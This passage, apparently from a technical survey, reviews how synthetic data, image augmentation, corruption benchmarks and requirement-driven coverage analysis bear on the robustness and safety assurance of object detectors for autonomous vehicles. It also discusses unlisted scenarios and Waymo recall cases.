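The figures for Mixup, Cutout and CutMix come from earlier papers, so training details may differ. The last three rows are more comparable, and in them most of the gain appears to come from choosing plausible objects. On the larger COCO dataset, SemAug raised another detector's score from 39.6 to 42.7, averaged over five training runs.

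Heisler and colleagues also removed every image of one class from the PASCAL training set, then pasted cut-outs of that class into the remaining images, repeating this for five classes in turn. Average precision for the removed class was 78.2 for bicycles, 67.4 for birds and 64.6 for aeroplanes, but only 39.9 for boats and 37.9 for bottles. Scores for the other 19 classes hardly changed. A detector can therefore learn a class from pasted objects alone, with mixed success. But the cut-outs came from real photographs, so engineers who want to add a class such as wheelchair users still need photographs of them.

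The random scaling ignores distance, so a pasted pedestrian can be taller than the van beside them. The method also raises a safety concern because it aims to make the network better at predicting objects from their context, which helps on a benchmark where most objects are in their usual places. Random pasting scored lower but might prepare a detector better for objects in unusual places, such as a person lying in a motorway lane, although the experiments did not test this.

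### Scenes from simulators and image generators

A simulator can stage situations that are missing from a dataset because they are too rare or dangerous to record, such as a child running in front of a car, and can calculate the bounding boxes exactly. But simulated people, materials and light look different from those in a camera image. Researchers call the resulting loss of performance on real images the synthetic-to-real gap.

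Image generators offer a compromise because they can change the weather in a real photograph. In *Object detection in adverse weather conditions for autonomous vehicles using Instruct Pix2Pix*, Gurbindo, Brando and colleagues (2025) gave a generator written instructions such as "Add dense fog to the image." They then trained detectors on either clear images alone or about the same total number of clear and altered images. They did this separately with images from the driving simulator CARLA and real photographs from BDD100K. The real bad-weather test images came from another dataset, ACDC.

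The table gives the mean average precision of Faster R-CNN at an IoU threshold of 0.5, first after training on clear images and then after training on the mixture.

| Test condition | Simulator | Real photographs |
|---|---|---|
| Clear | 0.881 → 0.838 | 0.635 → 0.728 |
| Fog | 0.635 → 0.781 | 0.429 → 0.449 |
| Night | 0.556 → 0.717 | 0.345 → 0.413 |
| Rain | 0.680 → 0.688 | 0.348 → 0.375 |
| Snow | n/a | 0.413 → 0.435 |

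The gain in fog was 0.146 in the simulator but only 0.020 on real photographs. The largest gain on real photographs was in clear weather, which suggests that much of the improvement had little to do with learning about weather. The improvement may also be partly chance, since the team apparently trained each model once and estimated uncertainty only by resampling the test images.

Two versions of YOLOv10 did not clearly improve on the real images. After artificial night scenes were added to the training set, the medium-sized version's average precision for pedestrians at night fell from 0.222 to 0.173. Faster R-CNN's rose from 0.415 to 0.500, so the same augmented images can help one detector and harm another.

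### Label errors in generated images

The generator sometimes erased objects or distorted the scene, so Gurbindo and colleagues checked the results by hand. Of the versions generated from 4,247 photographs, they kept 97% for night, 89% for snow, 81% for rain and 70% for fog.

Augmentation breaks the condition that labels match the image if it erases a pedestrian and reviewers miss the change, leaving a box around empty road, or if it adds a car that was not in the original image and so has no box.

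Checking also changes the mix of images. The team removed images with missing objects or extreme changes, and also kept the generator's changes weak to avoid such errors. But real fog can be extreme enough to hide a car completely, so the fog that passes the check is probably milder than the worst fog on the road.

### Corruption benchmarks

In testing, engineers use altered images to measure how much a detector's performance drops. Michaelis, Mitzkus and colleagues (2019), in *Benchmarking Robustness in Object Detection*, created the benchmark that many later studies build on. They applied 15 corruptions, including noise, blur, snow, fog and JPEG compression, to three datasets at five levels of severity, which gives 75 altered versions of each test set. They summarise the results with two numbers:

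mPC = (1/15) Σ_c (1/5) Σ_s P(c, s)

rPC = mPC ÷ P(clean)

P(c, s) is the average precision for corruption c at severity s. The first number is the mean performance under corruption, and the second is the share of the clean performance that remains. Faster R-CNN kept 60% of its clean score on PASCAL, 50% on COCO and only 33% on the street scenes of Cityscapes, which contain many small objects.

More recent detectors are still vulnerable to image corruption. *Self-Aware Object Detection via Degradation Manifolds* (2026) tested three recent YOLO versions and RT-DETR, a transformer-based detector, on corrupted COCO images, and all four lost performance steadily as severity rose. Sensitivity also depends on the camera. In *WiSE-OD* (2025), changes in contrast appeared to harm detection more in infrared images, which already have little contrast. For software that outlines camouflaged objects,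 *COD10K-C* (2026) found blur and noise much more harmful than changes in colour and brightness.

The severity levels do not reliably indicate how much an image changes. In *A Causally Grounded Taxonomy for Image Degradation Robustness Evaluation*, Becker, Weiss and colleagues (2026) measured the effect of 59 kinds of degradation from three software collections. Level 1 of "Gaussian blur" leaves the image unchanged in one collection but measurably blurs it in another. Five of the 24 degradations in one collection produced no measurable change in pixel values at any level, so a detector that keeps its full score on them has not shown robustness.

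"Elastic transform" warps the image, but its second level distorts pictures more than its fifth. The benchmark also violates the label condition, because it doesn't warp the boxes to match the image. A detector that correctly locates an object in its new position can therefore lose points.

Becker and colleagues also simulated 16 camera and system faults, such as damaged sensors and memory errors. Some caused abrupt failures that the 15 standard corruptions do not represent well, so a good score on those corruptions is little evidence of how well a model will work with a faulty camera.

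Even the amount of pixel change is a poor guide to difficulty. Michaelis and colleagues observe that fog alters nearly the whole image but leaves local structure intact, while impulse noise alters only a few pixels yet drastically affects detectors.

The measured effect of fog also depends on the scoring rule. Suppose fog lowers the confidence of every correct box from 0.60 to 0.45. With a fixed cut-off of 0.5, the detector misses every object, but average precision may barely change because the boxes are still ranked in the same order. *AegisBench* (2026), a test of detectors that search for missing people from the air, therefore reports both average precision and results at a fixed cut-off. For safety, results at a fixed cut-off are closer to how the vehicle behaves, but average precision shows whether a different cut-off could solve the problem.

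### Whether training on one corruption helps with others

Some evidence suggests that augmentation may help only against the exact changes used in training, which would require engineers to predict every condition on the road. Michaelis and colleagues cite an experiment in which image classifiers fine-tuned on one kind of corruption did no better on others. *SimROD* (2021) warns that augmentation for detectors can overfit to a few corruption types.

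Mintun, Kirillov and Xie (2021), in *On Interaction Between Augmentations and Corruptions in Natural Corruption Robustness*, studied how a classifier's error on a corruption relates to the similarity between that corruption and the augmentations used in training. They described each transformation by the average change it causes in a network's last hidden layer, then measured the distance between a corruption and the closest of 100,000 random samples from an augmentation scheme. They trained networks with 512 schemes, all built from nine basic transformations. For 12 of 15 corruptions, error tended to be lower when the scheme was closer to the corruption, with a rank correlation above 0.6.

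Training a network on images that look similar to a corruption can improve its performance on that corruption. For example, overlaid shifted copies of a picture look much like motion blur, and networks trained on such overlays did better on motion blur without training on it. Only a small share of the training images has to resemble the corruption.

The team then created ten new corruptions that differ as much as possible from the standard 15 but are about equally hard for a network with ordinary training. The table gives error rates on ImageNet photographs.

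| Augmentation | 15 standard corruptions | 10 dissimilar corruptions | Reduction in error, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Default only | 58.1% | 57.7% | n/a |
| Patch Gaussian (noise in square patches) | 49.3% | 56.6% | 8.8, then 1.1 |
| AugMix (overlaid altered copies) | 49.2% | 52.4% | 8.9, then 5.3 |
| AugMix with DeepAugment | 41.0% | 48.3% | 17.1, then 9.4 |

DeepAugment alters images inside another network, which produces a wide variety of distortions. Patch Gaussian and AugMix score equally well on the standard benchmark, but on corruptions unlike those in the benchmark, Patch Gaussian loses nearly all its advantage while AugMix keeps more than half. All seven augmentation methods tested on ImageNet did worse on these dissimilar corruptions than on the standard ones, but still better than default training.

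Michaelis and colleagues found clearer transfer in object detectors. They repainted each training photograph with the textures of a randomly chosen painting and added the results to the original data. None of the 15 test corruptions closely resembles this repainting, yet performance improved on all three datasets.

| Test images | Ordinary training | With repainted images added |
|---|---|---|
| PASCAL, corrupted | 48.6 | 56.2 |
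| COCO, corrupted | 18.2 | 20.4 |
| Cityscapes, corrupted | 12.2 | 17.2 |
| Cityscapes with dense synthetic fog | 18.7 | 26.2 |
| BDD100K, real snowy weather | 23.6 | 24.2 |
| BDD100K, real night | 21.5 | 22.5 |

Performance on clean COCO images fell from 36.3 to 34.6, but it stayed almost the same on the other two datasets. The likely explanation is that repainting destroys the original textures, so the network has to rely more on shape, which survives noise and fog better.

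These results suggest that augmentation can also help with conditions engineers did not target. For example, adding paintings could make a detector cope better with fog even if the engineer had never thought of fog. Detection also improves on real snow and real night scenes, but much less than on artificial corruptions. It therefore makes sense to train on a broad range of changes and expect some transfer to other conditions, though less than results on a familiar benchmark suggest.

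Training images don't have to look realistic to be useful. In *Stylized Synthetic Augmentation further improves Corruption Robustness*, Siedel, Regmi and colleagues (2025) applied artistic styles to synthetic images. This worsened the images' score on a standard quality measure, but training on them made small image classifiers more robust.

### How shared transformations inflate a result

Engineers who know the 15 test corruptions can raise the score by adding them to the training set. The result then shows that the network has learned those specific corruptions. Michaelis and colleagues therefore ask developers not to train on the 15 and supply four others for making choices during development.

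Some studies do not keep training and test corruptions separate. *Robust and Accurate Object Detection via Self-Knowledge Distillation* (2021) trains detectors on mild versions of the 15 corruptions in one experiment and tests them on the same types. The comparison between training methods is still fair because each received the same augmentation, but the scores do not show how the detectors would handle an unfamiliar corruption. *CD-FKD* (2026) also describes training on all 15, but it aims to generalise to new domains, which can be tested independently.

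Removing identical transformations is not enough, because similar ones can have almost the same effect. Mintun and colleagues recommend splitting the transformations into separate groups for training, development and final testing, as engineers already do with images, and making the groups dissimilar.

The fog study by Mohamed and Huang shows how large the inflation can be. They trained Faster R-CNN on 270,000 images from the Waymo driving dataset, either clear or with artificial fog, and repeated each training run three times. For the real test, they used 1,140 images from the Seeing Through Fog dataset. The table gives mean average precision.

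| Training images | Clear test images | Synthetic fog, 150 m | Real fog |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clear | 0.335 | 0.264 | 0.065 |
| Fog with 150 m visibility | 0.293 | 0.319 | 0.063 |
| Fog with 50 to 300 m visibility | 0.308 | 0.319 | 0.059 |

The augmentation raised performance by a fifth on synthetic fog but brought no gain on real fog, where training on the most varied synthetic fog gave the worst result. Training on an older synthetic dataset, Multifog KITTI, also brought no gain on real fog, with a score of 0.060, the same as training on the clear images it was made from. The study's main finding, that varied fog lets engineers use 25% fewer training images, comes from tests on synthetic fog, so it may not hold for real fog.

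The traffic-light study had a milder version of this problem, since adversarial training helped with altered red lights but not with real ones.

### How far synthetic data helps in the real world

The scores on real fog are so low that fog cannot be the only cause. The Seeing Through Fog images come from a different region than the Waymo images, which could also lower the scores, as could a different camera or different labelling practices. Testing on clear images from Seeing Through Fog would have helped to separate these causes.

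Mohamed and Huang next trained a detector on about 800 real fog images, and it reached 0.255 on the held-out part of the dataset. These images helped far more than 270,000 synthetic ones, although the detector also learned about the camera and the location from them.

Training first on synthetic fog and then on the real images initially made the result worse, at 0.236 to 0.249. The team then tried several learning rates, which control how much each training step changes the network. At ten times the usual rate, the results were 0.257 and 0.261 with Clear2Fog and 0.267 with Multifog KITTI. The best gain over real images alone was 0.012. This gain may be overstated, because the team compared the learning rates on the test images and apparently did not try the higher rate on the detector trained only on real fog. A separate experiment with fogged KITTI images gave gains of up to 0.023.

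More realistic fog didn't help more, either. In a comparison with Multifog KITTI, 22 people chose the Clear2Fog image as more realistic in 93% of 440 judgements. But after pre-training on fogged KITTI images and fine-tuning on real ones, the detectors scored 0.272 with Clear2Fog and 0.279 with Multifog KITTI, a difference smaller than the variation between training runs. Engineers can't judge training images by eye alone, because people judge the colour and consistency of the whole scene and a detector may depend on other details.

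Training on synthetic weather sometimes improves detection in real weather. Michaelis and colleagues cite a 2019 study in which adding synthetic rain to the training images improved detection in real rain. *WILD SAM* (2026) reports consistent improvements in real bad weather for detectors that use laser scans instead of camera images. It combines simulated weather with unlabelled real recordings from the target conditions, which fits the pattern that synthetic data works best alongside real data.

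Augmentation also doesn't make detectors of different designs equally robust. *Bridging Multimodal Fusion and Expert Routing via Spectral Reliability Descriptors* (2026) added random blur and noise to the training of three detectors that combine images from different kinds of sensor. All three became more robust, but on degraded images one kept 97% of its performance and another only 92%.

### Filling gaps from requirements

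The studies above start with a transformation and examine what it improves, but engineers building a safety-relevant system need to start with the requirement and work out which images are missing. *A Concept for Requirements-Driven Identification and Mitigation of Dataset Gaps* (Moustafa, Bieshaar and colleagues, 2025) describes a procedure for doing this, developed largely at Bosch.

They divide the operational design domain into subgroups, which correspond to the cells of a semantic space, and each subgroup o has to meet a requirement:

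P(s ≥ τ | o) ≥ 1 − α

Here s is the detector's performance, τ is the target and 1 − α is the required confidence. Suppose the target is a recall of 90%, the required confidence is 95%, and every recall is equally plausible before testing. If the detector finds 19 of 20 pedestrians in a subgroup, the probability that its true recall is at least 90% is 64%, so the subgroup does not pass. If it finds 190 of 200, the measured recall is the same but the probability is about 99%, so the subgroup passes. If it finds 160 of 200, its true recall is almost certainly below 90%.

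Moustafa and colleagues call the first case a data gap, because there are too few images to judge, and the last a confirmed performance gap. Engineers can use this distinction to decide whether to collect test images or improve the detector. Moustafa and colleagues also separate uncertainty that more data can reduce from uncertainty that it cannot, such as when a pedestrian covers only a few blurred pixels.

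Training data can have gaps at three levels. A subgroup, such as rainy nights, may be rare. A class, such as cyclists, may be missing from that subgroup. Or the images may lack variety, as when every cyclist on a rainy night has the same bicycle and jacket. Counting attribute combinations would reveal the first two gaps but could miss the third.

The procedure has two stages:

1. Derive test cases from the requirements with combinatorial testing, using larger combinations only where safety demands it. Generate synthetic images for cases that the real data lack, and run the detector on them.
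2. For each confirmed gap that more data could close, generate training images, add them to the real ones and retrain. Then repeat the tests and revise the requirements if necessary.

The second stage is also meant to use active learning, which selects new training images partly by the model's uncertainty. The requirements add information the model cannot supply, such as how dangerous a mistake would be. Fine-tuning on weak slices differs mainly in that engineers choose images according to where errors already occur.

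To connect gaps with risk, the team writes the detector's expected loss as

R = Σ p(o) · R(o)

where p(o) is the subgroup's probability and R(o) is the expected loss within it. They argue that a subgroup with few training images tends to have a high R(o), which is plausible. They also say that small errors in rare subgroups can significantly raise the overall risk, but the formula implies the opposite. If rainy nights make up 1% of driving and the expected loss there is 0.2, they contribute 0.002 to the total. Halving the loss on rainy nights would lower the total by just 0.001. An engineer who minimises R would therefore have little reason to fill this gap. The separate requirement for each subgroup provides the reason, which makes it the more useful part of the method.

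Moustafa and colleagues describe a concept and report no experiment, so there is no evidence yet that the full cycle improves a detector. The design also has the same risk as in the fog study, because one image generator produces both the test images that reveal a gap and the training images meant to close it. A detector could learn the generator's style, pass the second round of tests and still fail on real rainy nights.

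The team recognises that synthetic images differ from real ones, proposes mixing the two in training, and plans to study differences in colour, blur and object position. To show that a gap in a subgroup has closed, engineers would also need real images from that subgroup that they had not used to find or fill the gap. Fifty real images of cyclists on rainy nights might be enough to expose a large remaining weakness. Showing a recall above 90% with 95% confidence would take about 30 cyclists if the detector found every one, and more if it missed any.

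## What happens outside the listed attributes

Visual analytics, combinatorial testing and data augmentation support conclusions only about scenes that the chosen attributes or the existing data can represent. For example, thirty correct detections of cyclists on rainy nights are little evidence that the detector will recognise a cyclist towing a canoe if nobody listed canoes as an attribute and no recording vehicle ever passed one.

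A detector may cope with the canoe, just as training on one kind of image change sometimes helps with another, but an engineer can't infer this from a coverage table. The words "or the existing data" matter because photographs contain more than anyone has listed. In the traffic-light study, the experts discovered the neglected bright red lights without naming brightness in advance, because the lights were in the test images.

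The claim covers five different gaps, and they need different remedies.

### An attribute nobody listed

A coverage table does not show missing data for an attribute it doesn't list. For example, a person pushing a wardrobe on a trolley still falls into a cell such as "day, dry street, adult, walking", and that cell may already count as covered.

Suppose 99% of the scenes on a route are ordinary, and the detector fails in 0.1% of them. The other 1% share a property that nobody listed, and there it fails in 20%. Engineers who build their test scenes from the list, without this property, will measure a failure rate of 0.1%. The true rate is

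0.99 × 0.1% + 0.01 × 20% = 0.299%

This failure rate is about three times the tested rate, and two-thirds of the failures come from 1% of the scenes. Testing more ordinary scenes would narrow the confidence interval but not correct the underestimate.

If unlisted scenes make up a share p of driving and the detector fails in a share r of them, they add p × r to the failure rate. Tests of listed scenes measure neither p nor r. An engineer who knows nothing about r has to allow for r = 1. That engineer would have to show that unlisted scenes are rarer than one in a million to claim at most one failure per million demands.

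Scenes drawn at random from real driving would include the property even if no one had named it. Among 1,000 such scenes, about ten would have it, and the detector would have an 86% chance of failing in at least one of them. But it would also fail in about one of the ordinary scenes, and an analyst looking at three images where the detector failed may not notice what two of them have in common.

### Differences within a cell

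Two scenes can have the same value for every listed attribute and still give different results. In *Can We Challenge Open-Vocabulary Object Detectors with Generated Content in Street Scenes?*, Mütze, Ilyas and colleagues (2025) tested open-vocabulary detectors, which look for whatever a user describes in words instead of a fixed set of classes. They used an image generator to paint a robot into many copies of one street photograph, each time at a random place on the road. The detector Grounding DINO then searched each copy for an "object on the street". It found the robot reliably in some parts of the road but repeatedly missed it in others. A list with entries for object, street and weather would put all these pictures in the same cell.

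Adding position to the list of attributes would not solve the problem, because the blind areas were in different parts of the picture in different scenes. They also changed with the detector and the wording of the prompt.

Some of the effect may come from how the pictures were made. Mütze and colleagues used a generator to paint other objects at random places, always in a box of 100 by 130 pixels. An object that fills this box would be small if it were near the car but enormous if it were far down the road. The generator may also blend objects into some surfaces better than others.

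### Interactions that the tests leave out

For the pedestrian scene with ten attributes, 21 tests cover every pair of values. Each test contains 210 combinations of four values, the number of ways to choose four attributes out of ten. Even if no two tests shared a combination, the 21 tests could cover at most 21 × 210 = 4,410 of the 9,866 valid four-way combinations, or 45%. Each test contains 252 five-way combinations, so the limit for those is 21 × 252 = 5,292 of 29,600, or 18%.

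Coverage is much lower for some groups of four attributes. Street condition, time of day, sky and type of road user have 5 × 4 × 3 × 3 = 180 combinations, and each test can show only one. The 21 tests therefore include at most 12% of them, and the 73 tests that cover every triple include at most 41%.

How much this matters depends on how many conditions must combine to cause a failure, which nobody knows beforehand. But engineers can at least see this gap, because software can list every missing combination. They can cover all the four-way combinations with 210 tests.

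### Cells that count equally

Combinatorial tests give a rare cell about as much weight as a common one. Burton and Herd's *Addressing uncertainty in the safety assurance of machine-learning* calls the difference between the estimated failure rate and the actual rate in operation an "assurance gap". Equal weighting made the estimate far too high in the earlier example of rainy nights, but it can also make the estimate too low.

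Suppose a detector fails in 5% of the scenes in one of nine cells and in 0.1% of the scenes in each of the other eight. A test set with equally many scenes from every cell gives a failure rate of (5% + 8 × 0.1%) ÷ 9, or 0.64%. If 40% of the scenes encountered in driving fall in the weak cell, the failure rate on the road is 2.06%.

Where engineers know each cell's true frequency, they can correct this by weighting the cell accordingly. But no reweighting would reveal the unlisted 1% in the earlier example, because the test results contain no failures from those scenes.

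### Concepts missing from both the list and the data

An engineer who has never thought of a canoe on a bicycle trailer, and has no picture of one, will not find it in a chart or a coverage table. *System Theoretic View on Uncertainties* (Gansch and Adee, 2023) calls this ontological uncertainty, where a model completely omits some relevant aspect of the world. The paper contrasts it with aleatory uncertainty, the randomness within a probabilistic model, and epistemic uncertainty, a lack of knowledge that people are aware of.

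An imaginary universe of two planets illustrates the difference between kinds of uncertainty. An observer who records the planets' positions can estimate how likely each planet is to be in a given region. Under this model, a planet's exact position at any moment is still a matter of chance, which is aleatory uncertainty. The estimated probabilities are also slightly wrong, which is epistemic uncertainty because they improve with every observation. Then the planets start to move in a way that contradicts the model, because there is a third planet. The observer can't fix this by estimating the old probabilities more precisely and has to build a new model that includes the third planet.

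If coat colour is not a listed attribute, the difference between dark and pale coats looks like chance in testing. Untested combinations and unknown cell frequencies are epistemic uncertainties, because an engineer can name what is missing. A canoe that nobody thought to list is an ontological uncertainty. Gansch and Adee concede that the boundary between the two kinds is blurred, and suggest judging by how surprising an observation is. A formal measure of surprise is the conditional entropy between the system and its model, which is roughly the uncertainty about the world that remains for someone who knows the model. It helps to define the idea, but engineers can hardly calculate it before release, because they would need the probabilities of events their model omits.

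Missing concepts often come from the *semantic gap*, the difference between what people intend a system to do and what they explicitly specify. The intention "don't hit people" covers a child playing inside a cardboard box, but a requirement to detect every visible pedestrian above a certain height may not. Burton and Herd trace the gap to an unpredictable environment, a complex system, and the transfer of decisions to a machine that does not understand context as a person does. A list of attributes is part of the explicit specification, so it has the same gap.

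Burton and Herd also use a four-level scale of uncertainty, developed by the economist Dow, to show why better statistics cannot help. Confidence intervals belong to the lower levels. Ontological uncertainty belongs to the top level, where people don't know the system's underlying structure and reliable numbers are no longer possible. Only someone with knowledge from outside the system can resolve it. A measured failure rate of 0.1% with a narrow interval can therefore be correct for the listed scenes but irrelevant to the canoe.

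### Unusual objects on the road

Datasets of odd objects on roads give some idea of how detectors handle things their developers did not list. Ilyas, Freeman and Rottmann (2024), in *On the Potential of Open-Vocabulary Models for Object Detection*, tested four open-vocabulary detectors on three such datasets. The table gives the best average precision on each.

| Dataset | Typical objects | Best detector | Average precision |
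|---|---|---|---|
| RoadObstacle21 | Stuffed toys, bottles, sleighs, tree stumps | Grounding DINO | 48.3% |
| LostAndFound | Small items at various distances | Grounding DINO | 25.4% |
| RoadAnomaly21 | Very large objects, mostly animals | YOLO-World | 21.2% |

These figures average over IoU thresholds from 0.5 to 0.95, so a correctly placed box of the wrong size lowers the score, even though it might be good enough to make a car brake. Ilyas and colleagues also found that the detectors often did worse on small objects far from the camera. They used general prompts that did not name the objects, and the detectors sometimes marked things the prompts did not describe. Given a prompt for unusual items on an isolated road, one detector marked ordinary cars.

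Counts of missed objects are easier to interpret. Mütze and colleagues took 179 LostAndFound photographs, each with one labelled object, and used an image generator to replace each object about 20 times with strange hybrids. The prompts combined up to four random words. The table shows the share of objects that each detector missed at a very low confidence cut-off of 0.1.

| Detector | Prompt | Real objects missed | Generated objects missed |
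|---|---|---|---|
| Grounding DINO | "object" | 14% | 16% |
| Grounding DINO | "obstacle on the street" | 34% | 38% |
| YOLO-World | "object on the street" | 26% | 49% |
| YOLO-World | "obstacle on the street" | 95% | 99% |
| Faster R-CNN | none | 79% | 38% |

Faster R-CNN, which has a fixed set of classes, missed most of the 179 real objects. Grounding DINO missed only 12 with its best prompt, "object . animal . person". Training on a very broad range of images and text therefore narrows the gap considerably. But the prompt works like a very short list of attributes, and replacing "object" with "obstacle on the street" more than doubled the share of real objects that Grounding DINO missed.

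The better prompts also produced many extra boxes. With the prompt "object", Grounding DINO drew 1,888 boxes that matched no labelled obstacle, more than ten per photograph. Many of these boxes probably contained real objects such as parked cars, since only some objects were labelled, but planning software would still have to work out which ones matter.

Mütze and colleagues created four sets of generated objects from the same scenes. Scenes with many misses in one set usually had many in the others, even though the objects were different, with correlations of 0.90 to 0.96. The correlation with misses of real objects was weaker, at 0.44 to 0.61. An object's position seems to have mattered more than what it was, so engineers may gain less than they expect from responding to such misses by listing more kinds of object.

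Newer detectors may well miss fewer of these objects. But even a perfect score would not close the fifth gap, because a benchmark contains only objects that somebody thought of, or that were generated from words somebody thought of.

### Familiar objects in odd places

Sometimes every object in a scene is familiar and only the arrangement is new. Ronecker, Foutter and colleagues (2025), in *Vision Foundation Model Embedding-Based Semantic Anomaly Detection*, mention a Tesla that detected active signals on a truck carrying traffic lights, and a car that braked for a stop sign on a billboard. Using an existing dataset made with the CARLA simulator, they tried to automatically detect simulated versions of both situations, as well as out-of-place objects such as robots.

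Their software divides an image into 256 patches, and an encoder called DINOv2 turns each patch into 384 numbers. The software compares each patch's numbers with those of patches from drives the car handled safely, and flags the patch as unusual if even the closest match is too different. A second version first outlines the objects in the image and averages the numbers for each object. The table compares both versions with GPT-4o, which judged the scenes from a prompt. Both versions discarded very small flagged areas before the comparison.

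| | Patches | Whole objects | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic lights on a truck, detected | 37% | 54% | 30% |
| Stop sign on a billboard, detected | 4% | 17% | 12% |
| Out-of-place objects, detected | 57% | 37% | 62% |
| False alarms on normal scenes, full dataset | 36% | 17% | 3% |

The patch version mainly flagged things that looked new. In one picture of a truck carrying traffic lights, it flagged only the truck, a Tesla Cybertruck, because the safe drives had not included one. Stop signs and billboards occurred in normal drives, so each had a close match. The relation between them was odd, but neither version represents relations. Ronecker and colleagues suggest adding scene structure in future work.

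Engineers could use such software to search a fleet's recordings for scenes that nobody had listed. At a false alarm rate of 17%, they would have to check 1,700 of every 10,000 ordinary images and would still miss most of the billboards. The GPT-4o version in this comparison dates from November 2024, and current models would probably do better.

### A pickup truck towed backwards

On 11 December 2023, a driverless Waymo car in Phoenix hit a pickup truck that a tow truck was pulling backwards, according to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 24E-013*, a defect filing with the US road safety regulator. Waymo (2024) said its software predicted the pickup's motion wrongly because the pickup and the tow truck persistently faced in different directions. Insurance Journal (2024) reported that a second Waymo car hit the same pickup several minutes later, when the pickup was still taking up more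 than one lane. Both collisions were at low relative speed, and nobody was hurt.

The software mispredicted the pickup's motion rather than failing to detect it, but the list of attributes poses the same problem. Any description of road scenes would include pickups and tow trucks, and probably the direction each one faces. The danger came from the relation between the two vehicles, because the pickup moved where the tow truck pulled it rather than where it pointed. Waymo may well have tested its software on towed vehicles, but evidently not in a way that exposed this error.

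The second collision shows that engineers can't treat encounters across a fleet as independent trials, because two cars with the same weakness met the same object and made the same kind of mistake.

Waymo began installing a correction on 20 December, nine days after the collisions. According to NHTSA (2024), up to 444 driving systems were affected, and all the vehicles had the correction by 12 January 2024.

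Two later recalls show that not all the dangerous situations companies continue to discover after release involve a missing concept. In NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), Waymo describes cars that stopped for a school bus but sometimes drove on before the bus had turned off its flashing lights or retracted its stop arm. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026) describes cars on faster roads that may slow down but not stop after detecting a flooded lane. School buses are surely on every American developer's list, and the software in the second recall had detected the flooding.

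### Restricting the domain and extending the list

Engineers have several ways to respond, each of which narrows some of the gaps.

| Response | Gaps it mainly narrows | What remains |
|---|---|---|
| Restrict the operating domain | All five, by excluding scenes | Surprises within the smaller domain |
| Extend the list after each discovery | Unlisted attributes and missing concepts | Whatever nobody has met yet |
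| Let AI models propose attributes | Unlisted attributes, differences within cells | Concepts the models do not know or cannot depict |
| Model the causes between attributes | Untested interactions, unequal frequencies | Causes missing from the model |

Gansch and Adee recommend prevention first, for example by restricting the operational design domain, because it makes other measures unnecessary. If keeping a company's vehicles off motorways cut the share of unlisted scenes in the earlier example from 1% to 0.25%, the true failure rate would fall from 0.30% to 0.15%. But the engineers' tests would show 0.1% before and after, so the engineers could not measure the benefit. They can also write the restriction only in terms they already have, because software can follow a rule against motorways but not one against unforeseen vehicles.

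For surprises within the domain, Gansch and Adee rely mainly on observing vehicles in use and updating them. They doubt that redundancy can do much, because designers can build in only what they know. Extending a test plan can require few extra tests. Gladisch and colleagues needed just 63 to include road friction.

How much it helps to deal with surprises as they occur depends on how many kinds there are. Suppose fleets in two regions each meet an unlisted situation once every million kilometres on average. The first region has ten kinds of situation, each occurring once every 10 million kilometres, and the second has 1,000 kinds, each occurring once every billion. After 10 million kilometres, each fleet has had about ten surprises, and its engineers have dealt with all of them. In the first region, they have probably covered about six of the ten kinds, so the rate of new surprises falls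 by about 63%. In the second, they have covered about ten of the 1,000 kinds, so the rate falls by about 1%. Developers call this second pattern the long tail, and Gansch and Adee consider ontological uncertainty its main cause.

### Letting AI models propose attributes

Large models trained on images and text represent many more concepts than a committee is likely to list. *Fighting AI with AI* (Mavridou, Gopinath and Păsăreanu, 2025) proposes using them throughout the assurance process. A language model would turn informal requirements into precise ones, and a vision-language model such as CLIP would check which features a set of test images contains. An image covers the feature "fog" if its embedding is similar enough to the embedding of the word. Engineers could then measure coverage without labelling images by hand.

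Mavridou and colleagues also use the term "semantic gap", but for the mismatch between requirements in words and a network that processes pixels. Their coverage measure helps with that mismatch, but less with the gap between intentions and specifications, because someone still has to name each feature. Their language model can help with this second gap by offering engineers several readings of a requirement to choose from. The coverage measure also depends on CLIP, which did poorly on details such as clothing in tests by Gannamaneni and colleagues. Mavridou and colleagues present ideas and do not yet measure how well they work.

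Mozumder, Pasareanu and colleagues (2026), in *SeFaR*, go further and search for features that nobody listed. Their requirement for robustness is

OK(x) ⇒ OK(Δ(x, f)) for every image x and every feature f in F

Here OK(x) means that the network meets the requirement on image x, Δ changes feature f in the image, and F is a set of features that should make no difference. The condition can hold for every feature in F and still fail for one outside it, so the method tries to enlarge F:

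1. An expert arranges features in trees. One rule reads "Color = or(Black, Green, Blue, _)", where the underscore stands for colours that nobody has listed.
2. An image-editing model changes one feature at a time in 100 images that the network handles correctly, making ten versions of each.
3. For each version that makes the network fail, a vision-language model describes what changed, both in the expert's terms and in its own words.
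4. Software groups similar descriptions and adds the most common ones to the trees. The next round tests these features individually.

The fourth step guards against mistaking a common attribute for a cause of failure. If the editing model makes most cars blue, blue will be common among the failures even if it is harmless. The next round tests the colour itself by changing cars to blue and nothing else.

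One of the networks controlled a simulated car that must not accelerate when another vehicle is less than 10 metres ahead in its lane. Changing that vehicle's colour to blue, green or teal consistently produced failures, and teal was not on the expert's list. In another test, a YOLOv8 detector on a NASA rover had to recognise traffic cones. Tree shadow was one of the features that led to failures, and it was also missing from the list. A third network, which looks for large rocks on Mars, failed in dust storms. The expert had listed dust storms, but the dataset had no pictures of them, so the method filled a gap in the data.

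Teal and tree shadow are modest discoveries because each belongs to a branch that an expert had already drawn, colour for teal and background for tree shadow. Mozumder and colleagues allow only the expert's features at the top level, because free descriptions there skip the intermediate steps. They also describe their trees as a limited sample chosen for convenience. The method is therefore good at refining a list, but less likely to find a relation such as "towed backwards". An editing model may also be unable to draw an object that was missing from its training data.

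*Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models*, an October 2026 research agenda, proposes using foundation models to keep enriching a symbolic description of the world. Testing, verification and monitoring in operation would all use this description. That would stop teams from working with conflicting lists, but a concept missing from the description would be missing from all three activities.

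### Modelling causes

A list of attributes doesn't show which of them influence each other. *Structural Causal World Models for Safety Assurance of AI-based Autonomy* (Zou, Stefanakos, Shahbeigi Roudposhti and four colleagues, 2026) describes a formal model that combines constraints, probabilities and causal links. The model sets out the conditions under which a system can operate safely, in a form that both people and software can check. *Causal Bayesian Networks for Data-driven Safety Analysis of Complex Systems* (2025) takes a related approach.

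In *What Today's "World Models" Can and Cannot Tell Us About Safety*, Zou (2026) explains why correlations are not enough. A model may learn that collisions are more common in poor visibility, but engineers need to know what would happen if visibility got worse and nothing else changed.

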